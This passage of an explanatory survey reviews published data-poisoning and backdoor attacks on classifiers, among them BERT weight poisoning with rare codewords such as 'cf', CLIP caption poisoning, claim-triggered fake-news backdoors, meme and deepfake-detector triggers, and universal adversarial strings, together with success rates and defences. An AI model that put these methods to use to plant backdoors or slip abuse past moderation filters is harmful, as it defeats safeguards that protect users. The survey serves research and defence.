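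‖f(z) − f(s + t)‖², with no pixel of z more than 16 brightness levels (out of 255) from d

The victim sees an ordinary partridge, correctly labelled and without a patch. Training on it makes the classifier label the surrounding region of feature space "partridge", and that region includes unicycles with the patch. A single poisoned picture would cover only one unicycle with the patch in one place, so Saha and colleagues made 100 together and sampled new unicycles and patch positions at every step.

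They tested ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added the 100 pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. The classifier's accuracy on patched pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while its accuracy on clean pictures was 98.2%. Poisoning the same data with visible patches and wrong labels, as in BadNets, brought accuracy on patched pictures down to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective. However, the victim retrained only the last layer, and the attack was weaker when more layers were retrained. In a variant of the experiment, accuracy on patched pictures was 50% when the victim retrained that layer alone and 65% when the victim retrained three. The attack was also weaker when the classifier had many classes. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 36%.

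### The same attacks under ordinary training

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated all three attacks, first in roughly their original settings and then under common rules. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both this paper and Poison Frogs, so it was not a hostile review. These rules included random pairs of classes, the usual flips and crops, and a limit of 8 brightness levels on the change to any pixel. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, 1% of the training pictures were poisoned.

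| Attack | Original setting | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker doesn't know it | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Turner and colleagues | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Saha and colleagues | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The pixel limit particularly weakens Turner and colleagues' attack, because it also applies to the trigger in the poisoned pictures, and their faintest trigger changed pixels by 16 levels. An attacker who expects nobody to look closely could get better results than those in the table. The original papers allowed larger changes, and some of their poisoned pictures were so distorted that their labels are hard to call correct, including a cat that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe as unrecognisable.

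Poison Frogs also depends on the exact picture. Mirroring the chosen picture left to right cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 7%. The attack might therefore get one known image file past a filter, but it is a poor way to hide a car or a face that looks slightly different each time it is photographed.

Later attacks partly overcame the problem with training from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020) showed that correctly labelled poison can make a network trained this way misclassify a chosen picture, and *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can also plant a hidden trigger. Because features shift during training, Sleeper Agent matches gradients instead of features. It alters the poisoned pictures until a training step on them resembles the step that mislabelled pictures with the trigger would cause.

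### Pictures with captions

Attackers need to alter pixels this carefully only if someone checks the labels. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learns from pictures and captions collected from the web, which nobody reviews one by one. Its two networks, one for pictures and one for text, map their inputs into a shared space. Training moves each picture toward its own caption and away from other captions. To classify a picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the nearest.

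An attacker can poison a model trained on captioned pictures from the web by posting a picture with a false caption. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on a dataset of 3 million picture-caption pairs. Three poisoned pairs, each with the same picture and a caption that fit the attacker's chosen class, made 40% of the models put that picture in that class, out of 1,000 classes. Like Poison Frogs, this attack has no trigger. For a backdoor, they poisoned 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, by adding a small checkerboard patch to many different pictures. The attack success rate was 50% with a patch that covered about 0.5% of the picture.

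The poisoned pictures needed varied captions. If they all had the same caption, training could match the pairs by moving the caption toward the pictures, leaving the pictures in their original class. With many captions, moving the pictures is easier. In the backdoored models, two unrelated pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs of pictures.

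Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The backdoor was about equally strong throughout, even though the poisoning rate fell by a factor of 60. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only once the dataset grew past a million pairs. This fits the face-recognition results, where similar numbers of poisoned pictures worked even though they made up very different shares of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models. Larger networks were also easier to poison. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

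### Current vision-language models

Image-text models remain vulnerable. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports attack success rates of 100% on a fine-tuned CLIP model and 99% on SigLIP, a later model of the same kind. It also reports 93% on a CLIP model trained from scratch, but that model classified only 16% of clean pictures correctly, so the result is weak evidence about models people would use.

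Most current vision-language models attach an image network to a language model, so the attacker tries to make the model produce a chosen piece of text. A plain BadNets trigger still works on them if enough of the training data is poisoned. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger succeeded every time on the open model LLaVA-7B when half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a rate taken from earlier work, and never when 0.1% were.

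An attacker could not poison half a dataset without its owner noticing, so the high success rates in such experiments mostly apply to an attacker who runs the fine-tuning. Newer work assumes less access. The attacker in *CBV* (2026) only publishes a dataset of natural-looking pictures and knows nothing about the model that others will train on it. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, at rates such as 2% and 5%. It targets recent models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

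Fine-tuning sets are often small, so the failure at 0.1% does not show that these models resist small amounts of poison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 examples per attack, and 0.1% of that is three examples. In some cases it had to raise the poisoning rate to 15% or 20% to get a strong backdoor. That is 450 or 600 examples, somewhat more than Carlini and Terzis used among 3 million.

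## Rare letter strings that make toxicity and spam filters miss messages

An attacker can change a picture's pixels slightly without anyone noticing, but readers see every word of a text. An early backdoor in a text classifier therefore used a trigger that looked like an ordinary part of the message. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted the trigger, "I watched this 3D movie", at random places in some negative reviews, even in the middle of other sentences, and labelled those reviews positive.

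With 100 poisoned reviews and a training set of 10,000, the classifier labelled 82% of negative reviews containing the trigger sentence positive. Longer versions of the sentence raised this to 90% at ten words and 95% at fifteen. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned classifier's 84.5%. The success rates slightly overstate the trigger's effect, because the classifier mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones even without it. Dai and Chen mention spam filters as another possible target, but they tested only film reviews.

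Their attacker has to get examples into the victim's training data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a codeword in a filter without altering that data.

### A backdoor planted before fine-tuning

In Kurita and colleagues' version of weight poisoning, the attacker publishes a backdoored BERT, for instance on a site posing as a mirror of the official download page, and waits for others to fine-tune it into filters. The attacker doesn't know the victim's fine-tuning settings but may know the data if the victim uses a public dataset. Otherwise, the attacker may have only a substitute dataset for a similar task.

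The codewords were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", all uncommon in a large collection of books often used to train language models. A common word would be easier for fine-tuning to overwrite and would also trigger the backdoor in ordinary messages, which could expose the attack.

Using a rare codeword only partly protects a backdoor from fine-tuning. In the threat filter, a codeword that never occurs in the new data keeps its weight, and that weight is the whole backdoor. BERT represents each input word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embedding of an absent word also stays almost fixed. But the backdoor in BERT also depends on the later layers, which turn the embedding into a decision. Every new example changes those layers, so fine-tuning can erase the backdoor even if the codeword never occurs in the victim's data. The Swedish road-sign detector was an easier case for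 the attacker because its owner left the layers with the sticker neurons unchanged.

### One minimisation inside another

Write θ for the weights the attacker publishes and FT(θ) for the weights after the victim has fine-tuned them. Let L_P be the loss on messages with a codeword, which is low when the filter gives them the target label. The attacker wants to choose θ so as to minimise

L_P(FT(θ))

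and also wants the fine-tuned filter to handle clean messages as well as one built from honest weights.

Fine-tuning minimises the victim's own loss, L_FT, so the attacker faces one minimisation inside another. To check a single candidate θ exactly, the attacker would have to run the victim's entire fine-tuning. The obvious shortcut is to train BERT on poisoned data until L_P(θ) is low, publish the result and hope that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues used this as their baseline.

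To improve on it, they worked out what the first step of fine-tuning does to the backdoor. The gradient ∇L_FT lists how fast the victim's loss changes with each weight, and the step moves the weights by −η∇L_FT, where η is the step size, also known as the learning rate. For a small step, the attacker's loss then changes by about

−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, a step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's loss, but if it is negative, that step weakens the backdoor.

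If a model has only two weights, with ∇L_P = (1, 2) and ∇L_FT = (1, −1), the inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a fine-tuning step with η = 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1. If ∇L_FT were (1, 1) instead, the inner product would be 3 and the same step size would lower the attacker's loss by about 0.3.

Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the published weights to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

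The second term penalises opposing gradients. In the example, it adds λ in the first case and nothing in the second. Training with this penalty favours weights at which the backdoor works and the victim's first step will not damage it. An attacker without the victim's data computes ∇L_FT on the substitute dataset. The approximation covers one small step, but the victim takes many, so the penalty makes the backdoor more likely to survive but cannot ensure that it does.

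### Giving the codeword a friendly embedding

The other half of the method works because fine-tuning barely changes a rare word's embedding. Before training with the penalty, Kurita and colleagues replaced each codeword's embedding with one that BERT would readily associate with the target label.

To find suitable words, they trained a logistic regression classifier like the threat filter and picked ten words with large weights toward the target label. They favored frequent words because these are more likely to mean the same thing in someone else's data. They then averaged the ten words' embeddings, taken from a BERT model fine-tuned on clean data, and used the average as the embedding for every codeword. For the toxicity filter, the ten words included "thank", "best" and "beautiful", so the embedding for "cf" starts out as a blend of pleasant words.

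### Toxic posts and film reviews

The toxicity test used OffensEval, a public dataset of tweets labelled offensive or not offensive. Kurita and colleagues put three codewords into each offensive tweet and counted how many the fine-tuned filter labelled harmless. They measured performance on clean tweets with the macro F1 score, which balances missed tweets against false alarms and gives both classes equal weight. A filter built from unpoisoned weights scored 80.2 out of 100 on clean tweets and labelled 7.3% of the offensive tweets with codewords harmless.

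| Attacker's data | Poisoned training alone | With gradient penalty | With penalty and new embeddings | F1 on clean tweets, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.3 |
| Substitute: Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.7 |
| Substitute: other tweets | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% | 80.9 |

The refinements add little when the attacker has the victim's dataset. They matter when the attacker has to use substitute data, and most of the improvement then comes from adding the new embeddings. The victim can't detect the attack from the filter's score on clean messages, which was slightly higher than an unpoisoned filter's when the attacker used substitute data.

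Half of the messages in the attacker's training set contained codewords. Using so many would risk detection if other people might read the dataset, but here the victim receives only the weights.

For film reviews, a single codeword was enough. The sentences averaged 11 words, and adding "cf" to one that called a film "lifeless" raised the model's estimated probability that it was positive from 0.1% to 100%. The full method succeeded every time, whichever dataset the attacker had. Poisoned training alone also succeeded every time with two of the three substitute datasets. With the third, a set of longer film reviews from IMDb, it succeeded only 14.5% of the time, and accuracy on text without the codeword fell to 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The codeword's position made no difference. XLNet, another pretrained language model, was about as easy to poison as BERT.

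Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers for a positive rating. This attack also succeeded every time, and the model's accuracy on clean text was 92%. Any reviewer who names one of these companies sets off the backdoor by accident, so the model has a lasting bias in that company's favour. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor that pushes a review toward a negative rating when it contains the phrase "strong actor".

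### Why spam was harder

The emails came from Enron, an American energy company. Many of the texts were chains of several emails, and the average length was 328 words. Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 codewords into each text, about one for every eleven words, which is the same density as in the film reviews and tweets.

| Attacker's data | Method | Marked spam passed | F1 on clean email |
|---|---|---|---|
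| – | Honest weights | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Victim's own dataset | Poisoned training alone | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| Victim's own dataset | With gradient penalty | 0.4% | 98.8 |
| Victim's own dataset | With penalty and new embeddings | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Substitute: Lingspam | Poisoned training alone | 97.3% | 41.0 |
| Substitute: Lingspam | With gradient penalty | 24.5% | 68.1 |
| Substitute: Lingspam | With penalty and new embeddings | 60.5% | 68.8 |

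The two 97% results should not count as successes. An F1 score of 41 suggests that the filter labelled almost every email harmless, with or without codewords, and its owner would quickly notice. The same objection applies less strongly to the 60.5% result with substitute data, where the filter scored 68.8, compared with 99 for an unpoisoned filter. Only the attack that reached 57.8% left a filter that anyone would deploy, and it required the victim's dataset. That rate would still be very useful to a spammer, because an unpoisoned filter passes only 0.4%.

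Kurita and colleagues conjecture that the attack was less effective on spam because spam contains such clear signals, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. The threat filter shows how this could work. A codeword with a weight of −6 lowers a message's score from 2 to −4. If the message says "bomb" five times and the filter counts repetitions, the score starts at 12, and the codeword lowers it only to 6, which is still a 99.8% probability of a threat. Kurita and colleagues did not test the conjecture, for example by comparing blatant spam with subtle spam.

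The attack settings may also partly explain the 58% result on spam, and better tuning might raise it. Kurita and colleagues chose these settings using film reviews. With the usual penalty, λ = 0.1, the model did not learn the spam backdoor at all, so they cut λ to 0.00001. They picked this value using some of the Enron emails, which an attacker with only substitute data could not have done.

### Larger steps and smaller batches

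In the tests so far, the victim fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples. Kurita and colleagues then varied these settings on the film reviews, with the attacker knowing the victim's dataset. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 65%. Reducing the batch size to 8 by itself lowered the success rate only to 99.7%.

With both changes together, the full method gave these results:

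| Attacker's data | Film reviews | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own dataset | 63.1% | 100% |
| Substitute datasets | 50.0% to 55.8% | 81.7% and 91.3% |
| None (honest weights) | 6.3% | 13.9% |

The drop may occur because the penalty relies on an approximation that ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Making the rate 2.5 times as high makes those terms about six times as large. The attacker could not fix the problem by also using the higher rate in the poisoning stage.

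On film reviews, with the victim's dataset known, adding new embeddings before the training with the penalty gave the 63% success rate in the table. Adding them after that training gave 35%, and new embeddings alone gave 39%. With a substitute dataset of Amazon reviews, new embeddings and poisoned training without the penalty reached 57%, slightly more than the full method.

Kurita and colleagues suggest that developers could defend themselves by fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. This defence is weak, because half or more of the marked film reviews and over 80% of the marked toxic tweets still passed at the higher rate. It also reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned film-review model from 92.9% to 90.9%. They could not test it on spam because training on the emails broke down at any rate above 0.00002.

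### Checking every rare word

Comparing hashes exposes a tampered copy of a model, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Kurita and colleagues therefore proposed checking the finished filter.

The check adds each word in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a sample of messages that the filter should catch, and records the share that the filter now passes. It then plots this share, the label flip rate, against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A rare string with no meaning should not change the verdict on almost every message. In the film-review and toxicity filters, the five codewords had much higher flip rates than all other rare words.

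The codewords were much harder to pick out in the spam filter, because the backdoor was weaker and they flipped the filter's decisions less often. The check is therefore least useful against a backdoor that works only some of the time, or only when a message contains many codewords, and a spammer could accept either limitation.

Testing words one by one is also less effective against triggers made of several words, as Kurita and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can test each of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary, but these form nearly a billion pairs. Searching for a whole-sentence trigger like Dai and Chen's is infeasible, unless one of its words activates the backdoor alone.

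Attackers can also use triggers that aren't rare. Li and colleagues, who built a defence against text backdoors, found that medium-frequency words were the hardest triggers to deal with. These words are common enough not to look odd, but not so common that clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones.

*BITE* (2022) uses a set of ordinary words as its trigger. In its film-review experiment, the set began with "just", "really" and "and". The attack edits a small number of training texts that already have the target label, adding or substituting words so that the chosen ones occur unusually often in them. To get a message past the filter, the attacker works in as many of these words as the sentence allows. Each word shifts the decision only a little, and none is rare, so plotting single words against their frequency would reveal little.

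Some triggers have no fixed words. In one attack in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model replaces the second half of each toxic comment with a continuation that is different every time, and the filter learns to treat the machine-written style as a sign that a comment is harmless. With 292 poisoned comments, 1% of the training set, about 99% of toxic comments altered this way passed the filter. Replacing the second half may have removed some of the abuse, although many continuations were abusive themselves.

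### Threats and extremist messages

Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the "cf" and "bb" attack on reviews and adds that such an attack "might help terrorist messages go undetected". Lohn notes that it might also allow dissent under an oppressive regime. Both uses are inferences, since the experiment Lohn cites included no terrorist or political messages. Kurita and colleagues did not test disinformation either.

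Kurita and colleagues' toxic tweets probably included threats, because the label "offensive" in the OffensEval data covers insults, threats and profanity, according to *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019). Where every marked tweet passed the filter, any threats among them passed too. But Kurita and colleagues did not count threats separately, so their results don't show how many there were or how serious they were.

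Another attack in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* replaces the first few letters of a comment with lookalike characters from other alphabets or from mathematical notation. The comment looks normal to a person, but BERT's tokeniser no longer recognises the altered word and replaces it with an "unknown" token, which serves as the trigger. Poisoning 87 comments, 0.3% of the training set, caused the classifier to miss 97.9% of toxic comments containing the trigger. With 876 poisoned comments and four replaced letters, it missed 99.45%.

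Of the 16,225 toxic comments in that dataset, 478 (2.9%) were labeled "threat". Even if all of the 0.55% that failed to get past the filter were threats, about four in five threats would have got through, assuming the test comments contained the usual share. So a planted trigger can very likely hide a threat from a toxicity filter. But these threats came from heated online comments, so the result is weak evidence about messages between people planning violence. The lookalike letters are also simple to counter, because a filter can detect them and convert them back before it processes the comment.

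*BITE* includes the experiment closest to extremist material. One of its four datasets comes from *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) and contains thousands of sentences from the forum Stormfront, labelled by hand as hate speech or not. The attack altered about 77 training posts (1%), all harmless and correctly labelled. The filter trained on them then passed 79.1% of the hateful posts that the attack had rewritten. Its accuracy on clean posts was 91.5%, compared with 91.4% for an unpoisoned filter.

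An attacker who could see only the posts they contributed did less well, at 63.3%. The rewriting also changes a message much more than adding "cf" does. The number of edits can reach 35% of the word count, and some of the 79% may come from the edits diluting the hateful wording. Hate speech also differs from threats and recruitment, though a forum like this may contain all three.

Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) wrote *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* with in mind communities linked to real violence, such as the incel movement. Their attack makes a classifier misclassify particular comments and uses no trigger phrase, so it doesn't test whether a codeword would work.

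No published experiment appears to have separately measured how well a codeword hides threats or terrorist messages. The toxicity results make Lohn's inference plausible, because the backdoor overrode insults, profanity and presumably threats alike. The main reason for doubt is that a filter for terrorist propaganda may rely on signals as strong and repetitive as those in spam, and even 30 codewords per text got fewer than two thirds of the spam messages through. The group would also need the platform to build its filter on weights or data that the group had poisoned, which is much harder than agreeing on slang that the filter doesn't recognize.

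Developers now also use classifiers to guard language models against misuse, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison these classifiers too.

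## Detectors of fake news, deepfakes and hateful memes

A codeword such as "cf" is useful only to someone who can put it into the message. Spammers can, because they write the emails, but someone who starts a false rumour can't make everyone who repeats it in their own words add a codeword. In *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead used the claim itself as the trigger. A fake-news detector with their backdoor gives the wrong answer on posts that make one particular claim, whoever wrote them, and works normally on other posts.

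### The claim as a trigger

Song and colleagues define a claim as a statement about something with a name, such as a person, place or company, that evidence could confirm or refute. The attacker starts with a set of labelled posts and extracts the claims automatically:

1. A program finds the names in each post, ignoring times, amounts and percentages.
2. A language model writes a question to which the name is the answer.
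3. A second language model turns the question and answer into a statement.

One post in their COVID-19 data says Donald Trump has announced a vaccine from "Roche Medical Company" for the following Sunday. The program picks out the company's name, and the two models turn it into the claim that Roche Medical Company will make the vaccine next Sunday. A post with several names yields several claims.

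Another program converts each claim into an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring claims. The group for the Roche rumour held 18 claims from 12 posts, all of them labelled fake. The attacker picks one group as the target.

Training then has two stages. The first adjusts a language model so that posts making the same claim get similar embeddings. For two posts i and j from one group and a post k from outside it, the loss is

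max(0, D(i, j) − D(i, k) + 0.2)

where D is the distance between two embeddings. If i and j are 0.3 apart and i and k are 0.4 apart, the loss is 0.1. Training lowers it by moving i and j together or k away, until k is at least 0.2 further from i than j is. A smaller second term moves each post toward the embeddings of its own claims.

In the second stage, the attacker flips the labels of the posts in the target group, makes ten or fifteen copies of each, and trains a classifier on these and the clean posts. During training, an extra output layer also learns to recognise posts from the target group, which strengthens the backdoor. The attacker deletes this layer before publishing the model.

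Song and colleagues tested the attack on COVID-19 news (fake or real), tweets (misinformation or not) and tweets by US senators (Democrat or Republican). They trained a separate model for each target group and tested it on other posts from the same group.

| | COVID-19 news | Misinformation | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dataset | 10,663 | 52,013 | 39,994 |
| Poisoning rate, BERT | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
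| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned BERT | 97.0% | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored BERT | 96.3% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, BERT | 88.5% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Attack success rate, GPT-2 | 89.9% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| Attack success rate, RoBERTa | 90.2% | 90.3% | 85.5% |

The poisoning rates include the copies. For BERT, the 173 poisoned examples in the COVID-19 data were only about 17 different posts.

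The success rates are based on few test posts, about five per group in the COVID-19 data. In the misinformation data, 364 of the 818 test posts came from a single group, accurate tweets about Hurricane Matthew. 47 of the 54 COVID-19 groups consisted of real news, so that experiment mostly measured how well the attack makes real news look fake. When Song and colleagues gave real-to-fake and fake-to-real attacks equal weight, BERT's success rate fell from 88.5% to 85.1%, which suggests that making fake news look real was somewhat harder.

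Single words are much less precise triggers. When the trigger was the most frequent noun in the target group, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the COVID-19 posts, but BERT's clean accuracy fell to 87.0% because unrelated posts also contain the noun. Requiring the three most frequent nouns to appear together brought accuracy back to 96.5% but cut the success rate to 69.7%. On the political tweets, the success rate was 18.9%.

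However, the attack worked less often when the test posts were further in meaning from the poisoned ones, with a correlation of −0.91 across groups. A rumour that changes a lot as it spreads would probably stop triggering the backdoor. The attack also failed in early trials on short film reviews, which contain too few clear claims to form groups.

### What the attacker must control

The attacker in this scenario trains the whole model and uploads it to a public repository, but can't change the network's design or the posts that users later check. Some of that control may be unnecessary. The attack on BERT still succeeded on 82.2% of the COVID-19 posts without the first training stage, and on 86.4% without the extra output layer. Song and colleagues don't report a run with both removed, so it's unclear how much an attacker could achieve just by relabelling and copying posts in someone else's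 dataset.

Of the three defences tested on this BERT model, two alter the input slightly and measure how much the output changes. These lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points, because the trigger depends on the meaning of the whole post rather than on any one word. The third defence looks for inputs with unusual embeddings, and it cut the success rate from 88.5% to 32.8%. The attack is vulnerable to this defence because its training gathers the target posts in one region of the embedding space. Without the attack's extra output layer, the defence lowered the success rate by only about 18 points.

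Song and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning any downloaded model on clean data, but they give no results for how this affects their backdoor. Kurita and colleagues did test whether their codewords still worked after fine-tuning.

A simpler check is to enter a few posts about the rumour and look at the answers. The normal clean accuracy in the table doesn't cover such posts, because the test set excludes the target claim. A moderator who suspected a particular rumour could find this backdoor in minutes, but the same check would not reveal a secret codeword. The moderator would also have to know which rumour to try, and a wrong answer on one topic can easily pass for an ordinary mistake.

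### Two dots at the end of a meme

Posts with pictures give an attacker a second place to put a trigger. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) poisoned a fake-news detector that combines text and images. The trigger was either a few bright pixels or a word such as "cf" or "lol" at the end of the text. Accuracy fell to 63.7% when half of the training posts contained a trigger word. They report accuracy instead of an attack success rate, so the result is hard to compare with others. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, a defence that groups training examples by the network's internal activity and removes suspicious ones brought accuracy back to 88.4%, close to that of an unpoisoned detector.

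Memes complicate the attack because their text is part of the picture. A platform's software extracts the text from the image file and passes both picture and text to the detector, so someone uploading a meme can't type a codeword directly into the text input. *Meme Trojan* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trigger made of two dots, "..", drawn after the meme's last word and sized to match the text. The dots reach the detector through both inputs, because the image network processes them as a shape and the text extractor transcribes them as characters.

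They chose two dots because one is a full stop and three are an ellipsis, both common in harmless memes. To make the trigger easier to distinguish from ordinary punctuation, they trained an image network to tell memes with the dots from memes without them, then blended some of the network's features faintly into the dots.

The attacker can add the dots to some training memes and label them harmless, but cannot control the training. Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of three datasets and attacked six detectors. The table gives the range across the detectors, first with the meme's text typed in by hand and then with the text extracted automatically.

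| Memes | Poisoned memes | Attack success, typed text | Attack success, extracted text | Clean accuracy, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, several kinds of hate | 85 | 93–100% | 83–97% | 60–65% |
| Reddit, misogyny | 80 | 90–97% | 48–55% | 69–72% |
| Twitter, COVID-19 and US election | 30 | 83–99% | 56–67% | 80–87% |

In the automatic setting, which is the realistic one, the attack was much weaker on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the text extractor's poor recognition. Another of their tests fits this explanation: on the Facebook memes, with typed text, a text trigger alone succeeded at least 95% of the time, while an image trigger alone succeeded 66% to 82% of the time. The attack appears to rely mostly on the text trigger, so losing the dots in extraction would weaken it considerably.

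The Facebook results look strongest, but those detectors were also the least accurate. A detector that chooses between two answers and gets only 60% to 65% of clean memes right probably passes many hateful memes even without the dots. The results include no unpoisoned detector for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success rate is due to the dots.

The same problem affects the test of a defence. Wang and colleagues added a small trainable filter to one backdoored detector to remove traces of the trigger from its features. The attack's success rate dropped to 26.7% on the Reddit memes and was 57.5% on the Twitter memes. It was still 100% on the Facebook memes, which they present as evidence that the attack is robust. But the detector's clean accuracy on the Facebook memes was 50.9%, so the filter may have left a detector that passes nearly everything.

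### Poison without a trigger, and poison that silences

In Enneifer and colleagues' attack on misogyny classifiers, the attacker first finds the "opponents" of the comment they want to protect, meaning the existing training examples that push the classifier toward the wrong answer on that comment. The method builds on TracIn, which compares gradients much as Kurita and colleagues' penalty does. The attacker then adds copies of the strongest opponents to the training data, either word for word or paraphrased.

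Because the poison repeats material already in the dataset, a reviewer would find no odd word. Enneifer and colleagues report that on two datasets a small fraction of poisoned examples could be enough to change how the chosen comment was classified, with almost no effect on other comments. They also report that the attack carried over to other models, and they present the result as a reason to develop defences.

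Like Poison Frogs, the method protects only one known item at a time, so it is of little use to a group that posts new abuse every day. Success can also vary widely between comments. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of averaging results over randomly chosen targets, which hides how hard some of them are to poison.

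A poisoned moderation system can also remove posts that should stay up. *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a spy from a rival platform who adds trigger words to harmless posts associated with a minority group and relabels the posts as abusive. The triggers include "cf" and the ordinary word "blank", placed near words that refer to the group. The classifier should learn to flag harmless posts that contain the trigger, and may become more likely to flag posts associated with the group in general. The paper reports that the attack reduced both fairness and accuracy on toxic comments and sexist tweets.

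### A pattern that already half works

A deepfake detector is a classifier that separates genuine faces from ones that software has swapped or altered. In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) began their attack with a weakness that such detectors already have, whereas most of the attacks so far began with a trigger that the model had no existing response to.

They took a detector trained on clean data and searched for a faint noise pattern that makes it call fake pictures real. The search repeatedly adjusts the pattern t to lower

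Σ ℓ(f(x + t), "real"), with no pixel changing by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255

It also randomly crops and flips the pictures so that the pattern doesn't depend on an exact position. Sun and colleagues then used this pattern as the trigger, on the theory that strengthening an existing weakness is easier than creating a new one.

Sun and colleagues also chose which pictures to poison. During training, a network sometimes gets an example right and later gets it wrong, and earlier work had found that poisoned examples with many such reversals contribute most to a backdoor. The team trained a model on a random selection of poisoned pictures, replaced the least useful 30% and repeated this ten times. With a simpler trigger, this selection method raised the success rate by about two to five percentage points.

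The data came from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 genuine videos and manipulated versions of them. The training set had about 47,500 frames, half genuine and half fake. Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the data, roughly 240 to 950 frames, when they used fakes mislabelled "real". In a clean-label version, they added the pattern only to genuine frames and needed ten times as many. At the highest rate, 20% of the data, about two in five genuine frames contained the pattern.

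The attack success rate reached 100%, with clean accuracy close to an unpoisoned detector's. The attacker only had to publish a dataset. But Sun and colleagues don't report how often the pattern fools an unpoisoned detector. Since they designed it to do that, some of the success would presumably have come without poisoning. They also tested no defence and don't report whether such a faint pattern survives the compression that video platforms apply.

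Other triggers for these detectors come from the face itself. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) uses uncommon facial features as triggers. It reports an attack success rate above 99% with less than 3% of the data poisoned and an accuracy loss below 0.2%. It also reports that these triggers withstood existing defences better than earlier triggers. *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024) extends the attack to detectors that look for traces of blending between a new face and the rest of the picture.

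### A trigger that nobody planted

Attackers can sometimes exploit a weakness that a detector already has, without poisoning its training data. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) trained a small network on more than 4,000 unpoisoned news articles to tell real ones from fake. It was 75% accurate. They then searched for a string of three tokens that would change its answer when added to the end of any article. Accuracy fell to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones, presumably with a different string for each, since each search has one target label.

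The search method, called UniTrigger, comes from earlier work by Eric Wallace and others. It starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and a batch of articles. It tries replacement tokens, keeps the combinations that most raise the probability of the target label across the batch, and repeats this with new batches until the phrase stops improving. The final phrase also works on articles that the search never used. On film reviews, two tokens reduced a similar network's accuracy to below 3%.

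Le and colleagues asked 78 people to rate the articles' readability from 1 to 10. With the additions, the average rating for 500-word articles fell only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0.

These results make it harder to say how much a planted trigger helps an attacker. It may help very little against a weak detector whose weights are public, because anyone can download the weights and search for a string that fools the detector. An attacker without the weights can run the search on a similar model, and the resulting string sometimes also works on the detector.

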